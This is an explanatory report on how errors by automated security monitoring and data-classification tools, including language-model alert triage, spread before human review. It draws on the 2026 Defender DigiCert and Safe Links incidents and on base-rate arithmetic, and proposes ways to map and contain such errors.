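# How errors in automated security monitoring and data classification spread before human review, and how to contain them

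## What these systems do and where human review comes in

Automated security monitoring software watches an organisation's machines, accounts and network traffic, flags activity that appears harmful, and often responds immediately. Data classification software reads files and messages, rates how sensitive each one is and attaches a label, which other software then enforces. Organisations automate this work mainly because of its volume. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, gives the example of a mid-sized organisation that receives 4,500 security alerts a day. Spending ten minutes on each alert would require nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks. In the institute's 2025 survey, nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated.

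A verdict is the software's decision about a single item, for example that a file is malicious, an account is compromised, or a document is confidential. Some verdicts are wrong. A wrong verdict takes a few minutes of a person's time if they read it first, but if software acts on it directly, a laptop may lose its network connection or a document may become unreadable to the people who need it before anyone has checked the verdict.

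### From an event to a containment action

An employee's laptop might start a program that nobody in the organisation has run before, and a few minutes later the program might contact an unfamiliar server. Each of these is an event, recorded as one line in a log. Most events mean nothing by themselves. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Its 200 employees and the services around them generate 415,040 events a day.

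Detectors pick out the events that deserve attention and turn them into signals. Some detectors are hand-written rules that match known bad patterns. Others are trained models. One learns what is normal for each person and device and flags departures from it, and another scores new programs by how closely they resemble malware. The system then combines the signals about one person or machine into a risk between 0 and 1. In Canale's design, a new signal of weight w changes the risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), and frequently triggered rules carry less weight. If the unknown program and the unfamiliar server each weigh 0.5, the laptop's risk rises from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.7, so the system raises an alert. Without further signals, the risk would halve every six hours.

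A language model may then assess the alert. In Canale's basic arrangement, the model receives the alert with up to 25 of the underlying events and returns a verdict, a confidence score and a list of the events it relied on. A verdict of "benign" with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert, and no analyst sees it. Stricter versions limit which alerts the model may close. Alerts that stay open go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors and responds to an organisation's security alerts.

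Commercial products can also act before the SOC does. Microsoft describes a feature of its Defender security suite, automatic attack disruption, that groups signals from machines, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and restricts them. This containment action could mean isolating the laptop, which blocks most network traffic but keeps the connection to the security services. It could also mean disabling the employee's account, and if the account exists in both the company's own directory and Microsoft's cloud directory, Defender disables it in both. The models used to make these decisions include graph models, boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models.

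A person gets involved only at this point. The incident page shows a yellow banner, and an analyst investigates. If the alarm was false, the analyst manually releases the laptop and re-enables the account. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes these steps.

### From a scan to a label and its consequences

Documents go through a different process. A training handout might show new staff how to fill in a tax form, with a specimen tax number in the box. A hand-written rule like the one in CIAOPS's *Your sensitivity labels aren’t doing anything* (2026) would label the handout "Confidential", because it applies that label to any content with at least one Australian tax file number detected with high confidence. The article counts it as an advantage that the rule leaves the user no decision to make.

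Contracts and business plans contain no such identifying number, so an organisation can use a trained classifier, a model that has learned from examples what a type of document looks like. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Auto-Label Policies to Protect Old Files from Copilot* (2025), Purview, Microsoft's data governance suite, includes about 75 ready-made classifiers. The article recommends using them to label thousands of old files that nobody labelled by hand.

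According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, a sensitivity label is only readable information stored with the file, and other mechanisms apply restrictions in response to it. Encryption controls who can open the document. Data-loss prevention (DLP), software that blocks or logs the movement of data according to its content or label, may stop someone from emailing it. Retention rules determine how long the organisation keeps it. One wrong word in the metadata of the handout with the specimen number could therefore make it unreadable to the new staff it was written for.

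The same label also affects how AI assistants handle a file. Office 365 for IT Pros describes using a DLP rule to keep labelled files away from Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Microsoft states that Copilot does not return encrypted items to a user who lacks the required usage rights. Text that Copilot writes into a Word or Excel file takes that file's label, according to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, so a wrong label can pass to new material.

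A classifier can also trigger restrictions without a sensitivity label. Microsoft lets administrators use the same trained classifiers directly in DLP rules for SharePoint and OneDrive (its file stores), Teams, Exchange email and individual computers, and in rules that set retention periods. A defect in one classifier can therefore cause errors in several places, and the people affected may not realize the errors are related.

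Labelling inside the Office applications can take the form of a recommendation, and the user can override it. Labelling by a central policy allows neither recommendations nor overrides, but it does have a simulation mode, according to Microsoft's comparison of the two methods. In 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros wrote that a policy never overwrites a label that a person chose. Microsoft has since announced an option, off by default, that lets a policy replace or remove such labels. Microsoft's *Auto-labeling scale increase for SharePoint and OneDrive* also announces a higher processing limit, which applies to existing policies without any action by the customer. This helps an organisation with good rules, but it also means that a bad rule reaches more files before someone notices.

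### Measuring a wrong verdict

The remaining examples use a fictional company with 50,000 machines. All of them run the same security software, which gets its rules and models from one central service and can isolate a machine or disable an account without human approval. One security operations center (SOC) handles the alerts, and central policies label the documents.

A false positive is a harmless item flagged as harmful, or an ordinary record classified as sensitive, like the training handout. A false negative is the reverse, as when a thief logs in with an employee's password from the employee's own city and the software doesn't flag the login.

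Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are correct. If the company's software isolates 100 laptops in a month and 90 of them carry malware, its precision is 90%. Microsoft claims 99% or better for its containment actions, based on its own production data and its own classification of the outcomes. If that figure is accurate, up to one action in every hundred is wrong. Precision doesn't measure how many attacks the software missed, and a system can reach high precision by acting only in the most obvious cases.

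Precision also doesn't measure how large the one mistake in a hundred will be. To measure that, the company needs the reach of a wrong verdict, which is the number of machines, accounts or records it changes. A false verdict about one laptop has a reach of 1, but a false verdict about a program that runs on every machine has a reach of 50,000 if the system automatically quarantines the program everywhere.

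Review delay is the time between an automatic action and the moment a person examines it. If the software isolates a laptop at 02:10 and an analyst opens the case at 08:40, the delay is six and a half hours. The delay ends when the analyst opens the case, though the laptop may stay isolated for much longer.

### Before the action, after it, or on complaint

Human review can happen at three points. When it comes before the action, the software proposes a response and an analyst approves or rejects it. Microsoft Defender has settings that work this way. Under one of its semi-automatic levels, an action proposed after a "suspicious" verdict stays pending until someone decides, according to Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*. A false positive then does little harm, but a real attack continues until an analyst approves the response.

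When review comes after the action, the software contains a suspected threat first and an analyst checks later. Defender's full automation works this way. Microsoft recommends it in *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, and it is the default for customers who joined on or after 16 August 2020 and have not divided their machines into groups. Some organisations may therefore run it without having decided to.

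In the remaining arrangement, staff review an automated action only if someone complains, so the SOC learns of a mistake when the person who lost access calls the help desk. Crowley (2026) found in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* that user reports, which concern real attacks as well as false alarms, trigger a response at 77% of SOCs, compared with 86% for alerts from security software on the machines themselves. Complaints mostly reveal mistakes that disrupt someone's work. An employee whose laptop stops working will complain within the hour, but nobody complains about an attack that the software dismissed or a payroll file that is missing its label.

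A system may mix these arrangements, and *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes a scheme for doing so. In its advisory state, a person approves each proposal. In a reversible automatic state, the software acts on its own, provided that staff can undo the action within a fixed time. A high-impact automatic state covers actions such as freezing the account of a critical service, which need authorisation in advance and a mandatory review afterwards. The scheme also measures oversight as the probability that a qualified person overrides the software within a set time, estimated from logs of past responses. An approval step scores low on this measure, as it should, if nobody is available to respond.

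### Scattered mistakes and shared defects

In one scenario that Kang and colleagues construct, a server renames files in bulk during an approved migration. Ransomware also does this, so the security software cuts the server off from the network, ends its sessions and freezes the account it runs under. The quarantine takes down a service that customers use. This mistake arose from the circumstances of one server on one day. When mistakes are scattered and have separate causes like this, a SOC can work through them case by case.

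A shared defect is a flaw in something that many verdicts have in common, so the same mistake appears wherever the same conditions occur. For example, Canale tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. On software built with tools represented in its training data, MalConv caught 99.92% of the malware and flagged 0.1% of the harmless files. Canale then tested it on harmless Windows programs built with a set of tools absent from that data, and it scored 18% of them above 0.999, indicating near certainty that they were malicious. A second model, which used structural features of the files, still separated harmless from malicious almost perfectly. The fault lay in what MalConv had learned, and a stricter threshold would hardly have helped because the wrong scores were already near the maximum.

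Suppose the invented company installs an application whose main program is among those 18%. The program is identical on all 50,000 machines, so the model gives it the same score on each. A test that reported one false alarm per thousand harmless files would not have revealed this problem, because that rate is an average over many different files and does not show what happens when the same file is on every machine.

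Hand-written rules, trained models and language models can all repeat a single error many times, because each applies the same logic to many items. A rule repeats its author's oversight, so the tax-number rule will label every copy of the handout and every other form that contains a specimen number. A trained model repeats errors caused by gaps in its training data. A language model that triages alerts follows the same instructions each time, and if those instructions lead it to mistake some kind of attack for routine maintenance, it may repeatedly close alerts about that kind of attack. Rules have the practical advantage that someone can read them and find the faulty line.

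### How far security teams let software act alone

Kang and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that fully unattended defence was not yet ordinary practice, and that year's surveys support this, with some qualifications. Crowley's survey of 444 security professionals found that 79% used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined SOC workflow. The other 43% used it outside one, often when analysts turned to a tool on their own initiative.

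In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 39% of 536 respondents used AI for automated incident response. Only 7% of those who described their deployment called it fully autonomous, meaning it operates with very little oversight. Both figures may be higher than for the field as a whole, because every respondent's organisation was already adopting AI or planning to. The survey also had a commercial sponsor, and Bromiley works for a security vendor.

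The broadest evidence on when people review AI actions comes from ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, which polled more than 3,400 people about AI at work in general. Of these respondents, 36% said that people at their organisation approve most AI-generated actions before execution, 26% said that people review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said that people step in only when something alerts them to a problem. One in five did not know. The security vendor Darktrace reports more caution in SOCs specifically. In its *Chapter 3*, 70% of respondents let AI act only with human approval, 14% let it take some actions independently, and 13% confine it to recommendations.

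These surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so their percentages cannot be combined into one estimate. Even so, requiring approval before the action appears to be the most common stated policy, with a minority of teams letting software act first. Unattended containment is probably more common than the answers suggest, because a respondent asked about AI may well overlook a default setting in a security product that has been isolating machines for years.

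Bromiley also asked where practitioners would trust AI to make decisions without human involvement. 37% were confident in it for incident response, but only 30% were confident in its ability to confirm that a threat is real, which any response depends on. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. Few can say how often this happens, because only 37% track precision, 25% track the share of real threats that the AI catches, and 17% track its false-positive rate as a formal metric.

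## How to trace the path of one wrong verdict

Suppose that at nine in the morning the invented company's security software wrongly classifies the main program of the payroll application as malicious. Every later step follows from that mistake and works as designed. The next update sends the verdict to all 50,000 machines, and each one quarantines the program. The mail system receives the program's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and holds back every message with the installer attached. A firewall blocks the web address the program connects to. The alert system opens an incident for each machine, and overnight the security software's vendor adds the fingerprint to a list that other vendors read.

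To predict where a verdict will spread, the company has to know which channels can carry it. Two Microsoft Defender incidents in 2026 show several of these channels.

### A detection update and the DigiCert certificates

Antivirus vendors regularly send customers detection updates, which are files of patterns for recognising malware. Every machine that installs an update applies the same patterns, so a mistake can reach all customers within hours, just as protection against a new threat can. The faulty files behind the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the Cloudflare outage of 2025 also went out through central distribution.

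On 30 April 2026, Microsoft released a Defender update containing a detection for a trojan it called Cerdigent. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the detection flagged legitimate root certificates belonging to DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, and that in some cases Defender removed them from the machine.

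A root certificate is the end point of a chain of signatures. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed document stating that a certain cryptographic key belongs to the bank. The browser checks who signed it, then who vouches for that signer, and so on until it reaches a root certificate. Windows trusts the root because it is on a list stored on the machine, called the trust store. Windows checks the signature on a new program in the same way. If a root disappears from the trust store, every chain that ends there can fail, and the machine may reject legitimate websites and programs. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert certificates as malware* identifies the two roots as DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4, and reports that virtually every Windows machine has them.

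The detection began with a real attack. In early April, according to Notebookcheck, attackers sent DigiCert's support team a malicious ZIP file disguised as a customer's screenshot. They took over two of the team's computers and obtained initialisation codes for code-signing certificates, which software makers use to sign their programs. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. According to the company's statement in Neowin's *Microsoft Defender flagging Cerdigent trojan malware on Windows 11 Server PCs worldwide*, it had linked 27 of them to the attackers and revoked the other 33 as a precaution. Some of the certificates had been used to sign malware from the Zhong Stealer family, and Microsoft added detections to protect its customers from programs signed this way.

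The revoked certificates were at the bottom of their chains, where each one authenticates only the software its holder signs. A root certificate is at the top, and everything below it depends on it, including certificates the attackers never touched. Underhill and Notebookcheck both call the detection too broad because it caught the roots as well. It is less clear why a pattern meant for the revoked certificates also matched the roots. Microsoft said publicly only that "false positive alerts were mistakenly triggered" and that it had updated the logic. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) quotes the security researcher Florian Roth, who pointed out that DigiCert's last revocation was on 17 April, more than ten days before the Defender update, and wondered what Microsoft had meant the detection to do. None of these reports mentions a trained model, so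 the fault may well have been in a hand-written rule.

Users reacted to the alert as they would to a real trojan. Some organisations rebuilt entire systems, according to Underhill. Notebookcheck describes administrators who spent hours diagnosing service failures before they found the cause, and others who reinstalled Windows as soon as the word "Trojan" appeared in their console. These accounts don't give the number of affected machines, so the reach of the error is unknown. Some of the damage may also have appeared late. Patch Day Alert, a small blog, warned that a missing certificate can go unnoticed until a program needs it, which fits how certificate chains work.

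Microsoft repaired the damage through the same update channel that had caused it. Version 1.449.430.0 of the detection file corrected the logic and restored the certificates, but it could not restore systems that people had already wiped. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, told DigiCert's customers that they only needed to keep Defender up to date. Companies that hold back updates for testing got the repair later, and Notebookcheck reports that their administrators had to check the trust store by hand with a Windows command. It also mentions users who still saw the alert on version 1.449.446.0. On 8 May a forum user, triptotokyo-5840 (2026), in *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha*, still had the entry on screen although Defender reported its definitions as current. That may have been an old line in the history rather than a new detection,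 but the user had no easy way to tell.

### Objects that other software depends on

The incident did so much harm because other things depend on a certificate. A correct verdict can cause the same problem. In April 2026, iTnews also reports, Windows updates added vulnerable versions of the driver psmounterex.sys to a blocklist. The driver, as used in the backup program Macrium Reflect 8, had a serious, publicly documented flaw, so Microsoft had good reason to block it. But the block also affected backup software from Acronis, NinjaOne and UrBackup, and users could no longer mount their backup images as drives or had difficulty restoring from them.

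A count of the flagged objects therefore understates how many machines a wrong verdict affects. Suppose the invented company has one server that backs up 400 machines, and its security software quarantines a driver on that server. The software reports one affected machine, but 401 have a problem, and the 400 will show no symptom until someone needs to restore a file. A wrong verdict on a certificate, driver, shared code library, login server or server that translates web names into addresses can likewise affect everything that depends on it. An organisation can list most of these in advance, because it needs the same list to plan recovery from a fire or a power failure.

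### A web-address verdict and the Safe Links incident

Security products save time by storing their verdict on a file or web address and applying it wherever the same item appears again. Defender's Safe Links feature does this for links. It scans them while mail is on its way to the recipient and checks them again when someone clicks, in email, Teams or supported Office applications (Microsoft, 2026). The second check exists because attackers can send a link to a harmless page and change its destination after delivery.

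Because the service checks a link when someone clicks it, a new verdict also applies to old messages. If the service marks an address as dangerous today, a link to that address in a message from last year stops working too.

On 2 September 2026, Safe Links began blocking Google links. Microsoft attributed this to "an inaccurate security classification", according to BleepingComputer, which puts the company's first acknowledgement at 10:30 UTC. Users who clicked a Google Search link in an email or Teams message saw a warning that the website might not be safe. Safe Links rewrites the links in incoming mail. Copying the link into a browser did not help because, according to WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026), the block applied to the link itself.

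The error then spread to other products. Microsoft warned administrators that they might receive alerts and incidents in the Defender portal and in Sentinel, which collects security alerts from many sources. WinFuture describes a flood of them. An analyst who looked only at Sentinel would have seen one colleague after another apparently clicking on a malicious link, with no sign in any single case that they all had the same cause. The number of places where this can happen tends to grow. Microsoft has announced that dangerous clicks in Teams also create Defender alerts, a feature it turned on by default for eligible customers.

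None of the reports describes an automatic action that followed from these incidents, such as a disabled account, but one could easily follow elsewhere. If the invented company had a rule that disables an account after three clicks on malicious links within an hour, it would have locked out the employees who share the most search results with each other. Whoever wrote the rule would have had phishing victims in mind and no reason to consider Google links.

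The published times conflict. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reports that the disruption lasted about seven and a half hours, but also that Microsoft marked it resolved at 10:17 UTC on 2 September, before the acknowledgement that BleepingComputer records. WinFuture wrote at 16:26 UTC that the correction was still pending, so the disruption probably lasted at least six hours. Microsoft classed it as an advisory, a category it typically uses for problems of limited scope, and did not say how many customers were affected. After the fix, Microsoft warned that some users might still be affected while the correction spread through its systems. An incident already open in Sentinel is a separate record, and someone may have to close it by hand after the links work again.

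TechSpot adds that Microsoft was reviewing how it classifies the reputation of web addresses, and an earlier error had given it reason to. A year before, Microsoft's *MO1148487* (2025) reported that an anti-spam service had wrongly flagged addresses contained within other addresses, as when a newsletter link includes its final destination. Microsoft found more than 6,000 affected addresses. Some users could not open the links, administrators received alerts about dangerous clicks, and some messages were quarantined. Microsoft had to unblock the addresses before reprocessing the quarantined messages, because otherwise the service would presumably have caught them again.

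### Suppression rules

An analyst who gets hundreds of false alerts about Google links will want to stop them. Most alert systems offer suppression rules, which hide or close every alert that matches a condition. Such a rule treats all future matches as harmless on every machine it covers.

Around the time of the Safe Links incident, attackers were sending real phishing links through Google. KnowBe4's *Bypassing the Gatekeepers* describes a campaign that used six Google services to forward victims to a phishing page. One variant went through Google Meet, then Google Search, then Google's advertising service DoubleClick. Each step was a genuine Google address, and the attackers chose it to get past a different type of scanner. ThaiCERT relayed the warning to Thai organisations on 10 September in *Phishing Campaign Abuses Google Services to Create Multi-Hop Redirect Links* (2026). Nothing connects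 the campaign to Microsoft's error, but a company that had responded to the false alerts on 2 September by suppressing all alerts about Google links, and had then forgotten to remove the rule, would have received no alert about these links either.

In the DigiCert incident, Patch Day Alert advised companies that could not install the corrected update immediately to suppress alerts for the two certificates, identified by their unique thumbprints. This narrow rule is fairly safe, but it only hides the alerts. Defender would keep removing the certificates from machines that still had the faulty update. A rule that suppressed everything named Cerdigent would be much riskier. Smith, in *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha*, advises people who see that name on a downloaded program or script to keep the file in quarantine, because the mistake about certificates does not prove the file safe. Smith writes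 for a company that sells anti-malware software and recommends its product in the same passage, but the reasoning is sound.

Nobody complains about a suppressed alert, so it can go unreviewed indefinitely. A suppression rule should therefore match only the exact object that caused the false alarm and expire on a fixed date unless someone justifies renewing it.

### Verdicts that become training data

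Companies that train their own detection models need examples of malicious and harmless items, and the easiest source is the log of past verdicts. A new model trained on that log can learn a wrong verdict and repeat the error after the model that made it has been replaced.

Suppose the invented company's model flags 2,000 programs as malicious in a month and 200 of those verdicts are wrong, so its true precision is 90%. Analysts have time to examine a random tenth of the cases, so they correct about 20 of the errors. The other 180 or so harmless programs enter the training data as examples of malware, and the next model learns to classify them as malicious.

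The company's own statistics would hide the problem. If it counts every verdict that nobody corrected as correct, it finds 20 errors in 2,000 and reports a precision of 99%. If it also tests the new model against the same log, the model's score rises each time it repeats one of the 180 uncorrected mistakes. A test set made up only of cases people have examined avoids this but is much smaller. Correcting a verdict in the log doesn't remove its effect from a model already trained on it, so the company also has to record which verdicts went into which model.

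Wrong sensitivity labels can persist similarly when people copy files and build new datasets from old ones. A later section covers this.

### Copying between vendors

A fingerprint can also spread from one vendor's products to another's. Vendors buy and exchange lists of dangerous files and addresses, and many monitor VirusTotal, a website where anyone can submit a file and see the verdicts of dozens of antivirus products.

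In a 2010 test, Kaspersky Lab made 20 harmless files, added a false detection for ten of them to its own product, and submitted all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, as many as 14 other vendors were flagging the falsely marked files. Nothing in those files could have justified the verdict, so the other vendors must have relied, directly or indirectly, on Kaspersky's.

Ten years later, Zhu, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, tracked the verdicts of 65 products on more than 14,000 files over a year. Verdicts within certain groups of products were so strongly correlated that the researchers advised against counting them as independent. Correlation is weaker evidence of copying than Kaspersky's experiment, because two products may also agree when one vendor licenses the other's technology or when both are right. The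 reason hardly matters to someone counting votes. Neither study measures how common copying is in 2026, and vendors worked quite differently at the time of the older one.

Matching alarms are much weaker evidence when products copy each other's verdicts than when they reach them independently. Suppose three products each have a 1% chance of flagging a certain harmless file. If they judge it independently, the chance that all three flag it is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so an analyst who sees three alarms can be almost sure that the file is malicious. If two of the products copy the third, the chance rises to one in a hundred, but the analyst sees the same three alarms.

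### One error that looks like several

Even without copying, one error can look like corroboration inside a system that adds up evidence. Under Canale's risk formula, two signals of weight 0.5 were enough to trigger an alert, which makes sense if the signals are independent. But if a mail filter and a firewall both raise a signal because they read the same wrong entry on the same blocklist, the second signal adds no new information. The risk should stay at 0.5, with no alert.

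People can also mistake a repeated verdict for independent confirmation. On 3 May 2026, Hussain (2026), in *'Cerdigent' high-severity malware was detected*, posted a log on Microsoft's support forum showing that Defender had deleted two registry entries from the trust store, and asked why. An automatically generated answer appeared 18 seconds later, describing the deletions as the successful removal of a trojan and advising that no manual rollback should be necessary. Hussain could have taken this as a second opinion, but the answer drew on the log in the question, which contained only Defender's own verdict.

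About 45 minutes later another user, Sunil Vishwakarma, found the thumbprint from the log in DigiCert's published list and identified the alert as a probable false positive. A Microsoft moderator confirmed this that night. Vishwakarma's check was better evidence than the automatic answer because it used information from outside Defender.

Sandlund (2026) started another thread the same day, *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha*, in which a user reported alerts from Microsoft but none from SentinelOne or Arctic Wolf, two other security services on the same systems. All three usually raised the alarm in real cases, so the user correctly suspected a false positive. This reasoning works as long as the three services reach their verdicts independently. If the other two had copied Microsoft's detections into their own lists, all three would have agreed, and the user would have had good reason to believe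 them. A third participant in the thread had true information but wrongly concluded from it that the removals were a deliberate response to attackers exploiting the certificates.

A simulation in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) gives some idea of how much this double counting can matter. It models telephone networks in which AI agents use software tools from several vendors. Each tool starts with a trust score of 100 and loses points when it recommends settings outside the approved range, when network performance drops after its changes, or when it behaves oddly in other ways. A tool that falls below 70 is monitored more closely, below 50 it can lose the right to change anything, and below 20 it can lose all access.

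In the paper's running example, a faulty model update makes a tool recommend bad antenna settings, which lowers its score by 18 points. Network performance then falls, which takes off another 10, and an anomaly takes off 3. The score ends at 69, just under the monitoring threshold. However, the first two penalties may count the same event twice, since bad settings cause bad performance.

To correct for this, Sharma and colleagues group penalties that concern the same piece of equipment and fall within 60 seconds of the same logged action, then count only the largest penalty in each group. If the first two penalties in the example met those conditions, the tool would lose 18 and 3 points and end at 79, and its status would not change.

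Across 1,000 simulated runs, 23.4% of events produced penalties linked in this way. Counting linked penalties only once reduced the average penalty per event from 18.7 to 14.2 points and the number of unnecessary status changes per event from 0.31 to 0.19. The share of tools that lost access because of accumulated penalties, without a severe fault of their own, fell from 4.1% to 1.8%.

These results are for network management tools, with penalty sizes and fault rates that the researchers chose, so the percentages are weak evidence about a security product. The paper is also inconsistent about unnecessary revocations. Its discussion reports none, but it counts a revocation as unnecessary only if the tool's score was above the restriction threshold. That excludes tools that fell below the threshold because of double counting, so the 1.8% that remained is a more useful figure. It may be partly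 due to the narrow grouping rule, which misses a common cause whose effects take longer than a minute or appear on different equipment.

A security team can use the same method if it labels every signal with its source, such as the name of the blocklist or the version of the detection update. The software can then group signals from the same source and count only the strongest in each group. Without these labels, neither the software nor an analyst can distinguish two discoveries from one discovery reported twice.

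### Mapping the path

A company can work out most of these paths before anything goes wrong. It starts with one type of verdict, such as "this program is malicious", and identifies every product, list, dataset or person that receives the verdict and may act on it. Some of these appear in the security software's settings as forwarding rules, subscriptions and access keys. Searching the logs for the fingerprint of a past detection will turn up others that nobody remembered. The vendor has to account for what happens outside the company.

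For each consumer, the company asks whether it acts automatically, how quickly, and whether anyone can reverse the act. It then repeats the questions for whatever each consumer passes on. The alert system in the opening example does little harm by opening incidents, but a rule that reads those incidents may disable accounts. The answers for the payroll program might look like this, with invented times:

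| Consumer of the verdict | What happens | Automatic? | How fast? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security software on 50,000 machines | Quarantines the program | Yes | Within an hour | Yes, if quarantine keeps the file |
| Mail system | Holds messages with the installer | Yes | Seconds | Yes, by correcting the verdict and then releasing them |
| Firewall | Blocks the payroll web address | Yes | 5 minutes | Yes, but a missed payment run stays missed |
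| Alert system | Opens an incident per machine | Yes | 1 minute | Yes, by closing them in bulk |
| Account rule | Disables accounts with repeated incidents | Yes | 10 minutes | Yes, one directory at a time |
| Vendor's shared list | Sends the fingerprint to other vendors | Yes | Overnight | No, the company can only ask |
| Training data | Stores the program as an example of malware | Yes | Next monthly training | Only with a record of what went in |
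| Help desk | Tells employees to reinstall Windows | No | Hours | No |

The help desk belongs in the table because people act on verdicts too. In the DigiCert incident, an update restored the certificates but could not undo the reinstallations people had already done.

Comparing these times with the company's review delay shows which consumers will act before anyone looks at the verdict. With a delay of six and a half hours, as for the laptop isolated at 02:10, the first five consumers in the table will have finished by then, so the company has to rely on being able to reverse what they did. The vendor's list is slower but irreversible. Holding back new fingerprints for one working day would let a person see them first, but other vendors' customers would learn of real malware a day later.

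The reversibility column may overstate what can be undone. A repair may depend on the thing that the error removed, for example when a machine needs a root certificate to verify the download that would restore it. A repair may also reach only part of the company because some machines receive updates late. A small trial is a better check than a settings page. The company can do what Kaspersky did and deliberately mark a harmless file of its own making as malicious, in a test group of a few machines with sharing to outside vendors switched off. It can then follow the file's fingerprint through the logs, withdraw the verdict, and note which effects disappear on their own.

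The map is also useful after a real error. Sharma and colleagues describe a search that starts from the log of everything a faulty tool changed during the previous 72 hours and follows the recorded dependencies from each changed item to the services that rely on it. In their example, 847 changes to 12 radio cells affected three services, and staff can repair the most important ones first. The release time of the faulty update is a safer starting point than any fixed number of hours. The forum post announcing Microsoft's corrected update dates from the afternoon of 3 May, so a 72-hour search from then would start on the afternoon of 30 April, possibly some hours after the faulty detection went out.

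Letting software restrict everything the search finds would be a mistake. In the simulation, the system automatically lowered the trust scores of tools that depended on a faulty one. It caught 91.7% of the affected tools, but 31.7% of the tools it restricted for this reason had nothing observably wrong with them. The results make a good list for people to check, but using them to trigger further automatic action would create new wrong verdicts while staff were still correcting the old ones.

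## How to estimate the damage done before anyone looks

A map of the verdict's path shows which products will act on a mistake, but not how many mistakes to expect or how many machines each one will have changed by the time an analyst opens the case. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of both, but scattered mistakes and shared defects need different calculations.

### Precision when attacks are rare

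Suppose the invented company's software examines 10 million events a day, and 100 of them are part of attacks. The base rate, the share of events that are harmful, is 1 in 100,000. The software catches 95% of the attack events. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that it flags, is 0.1%.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attack events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10 million events are attacks, it raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision is 95 divided by 10,095, or about 0.9%, so an analyst has to open about 106 alerts on average to find one attack event.

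The general formula is Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied to this problem:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

In this formula, b is the base rate, d is the detection rate (the share of attack events that the software catches), and f is the false-positive rate. With b = 0.00001, d = 0.95 and f = 0.001, the result is again 0.9%.

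Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even software that caught every trace would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of about two-thirds. At 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 reduces precision from about 66% to 58%. In the invented company, catching every attack event would likewise raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while a false-positive rate ten times lower would raise it to 8.7%.

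Axelsson chose these numbers as reasonable assumptions, and real base rates are hard to find. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026) allows a rough comparison. The security company CrowdStrike identifies more than 14 million leads a day for further analysis and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year. That is roughly 100 notifications a day, or one for every 140,000 leads. A notification means a likely attack rather than a confirmed one, and the count covers many customers, but the ratio is close to the one in the example.

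Automatic containment needs far higher precision. Microsoft claims 99% precision for its containment actions. To match that, the invented company's software could raise only about one false alarm a day alongside its 95 true ones, a false-positive rate of about one in ten million.

The false-positive rate can also change after testing. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless ones. Over the next eleven months, the actual rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another, although the model still ranked malware above harmless files almost perfectly. At 0.62%, the invented company would get 62,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

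### What a growing queue does to review delay

If the company's SOC can review 500 alerts a day and 10,095 arrive, the backlog grows by 9,595 a day. When the team works in order of arrival, the newest alert has to wait

(a − m) × t / m days,

where a is the number of alerts that arrive each day, m the number the team reviews and t the number of days since the backlog began. An alert that arrives at the end of the first day waits 19 days. At the end of the first week the wait is 134 days. A laptop that the software wrongly isolates that evening would stay offline for more than four months unless its user complained.

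If the team read the newest alerts first, review delay would be short for the 5% of alerts that someone opens, and the rest would never be reviewed. The SOC's average delay would look excellent because it leaves out unopened alerts. A useful report therefore gives the share of alerts reviewed next to the delay. If the 500 reviewed alerts were a random selection, they would include about 5 of the day's 95 true alarms.

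Sorting alerts by seriousness does better if the scores are good. In Canale's simulated company, signatures, which match known bad patterns, found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 false positives a day, they found 1%. The weighted risk score described earlier found 49% with only ten false positives a day. Ranking gets harder as a company grows. With ten times the people and traffic, one of the better methods found 32% of attacks, down from 62% under the same limit. These are best-case figures because the simulation logs everything, which real companies don't do.

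Hiring would barely help the invented company, because a team twice as large would still fall 9,095 alerts further behind each day. Reducing the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.004% would leave 495 alerts a day, which the existing team could just manage.

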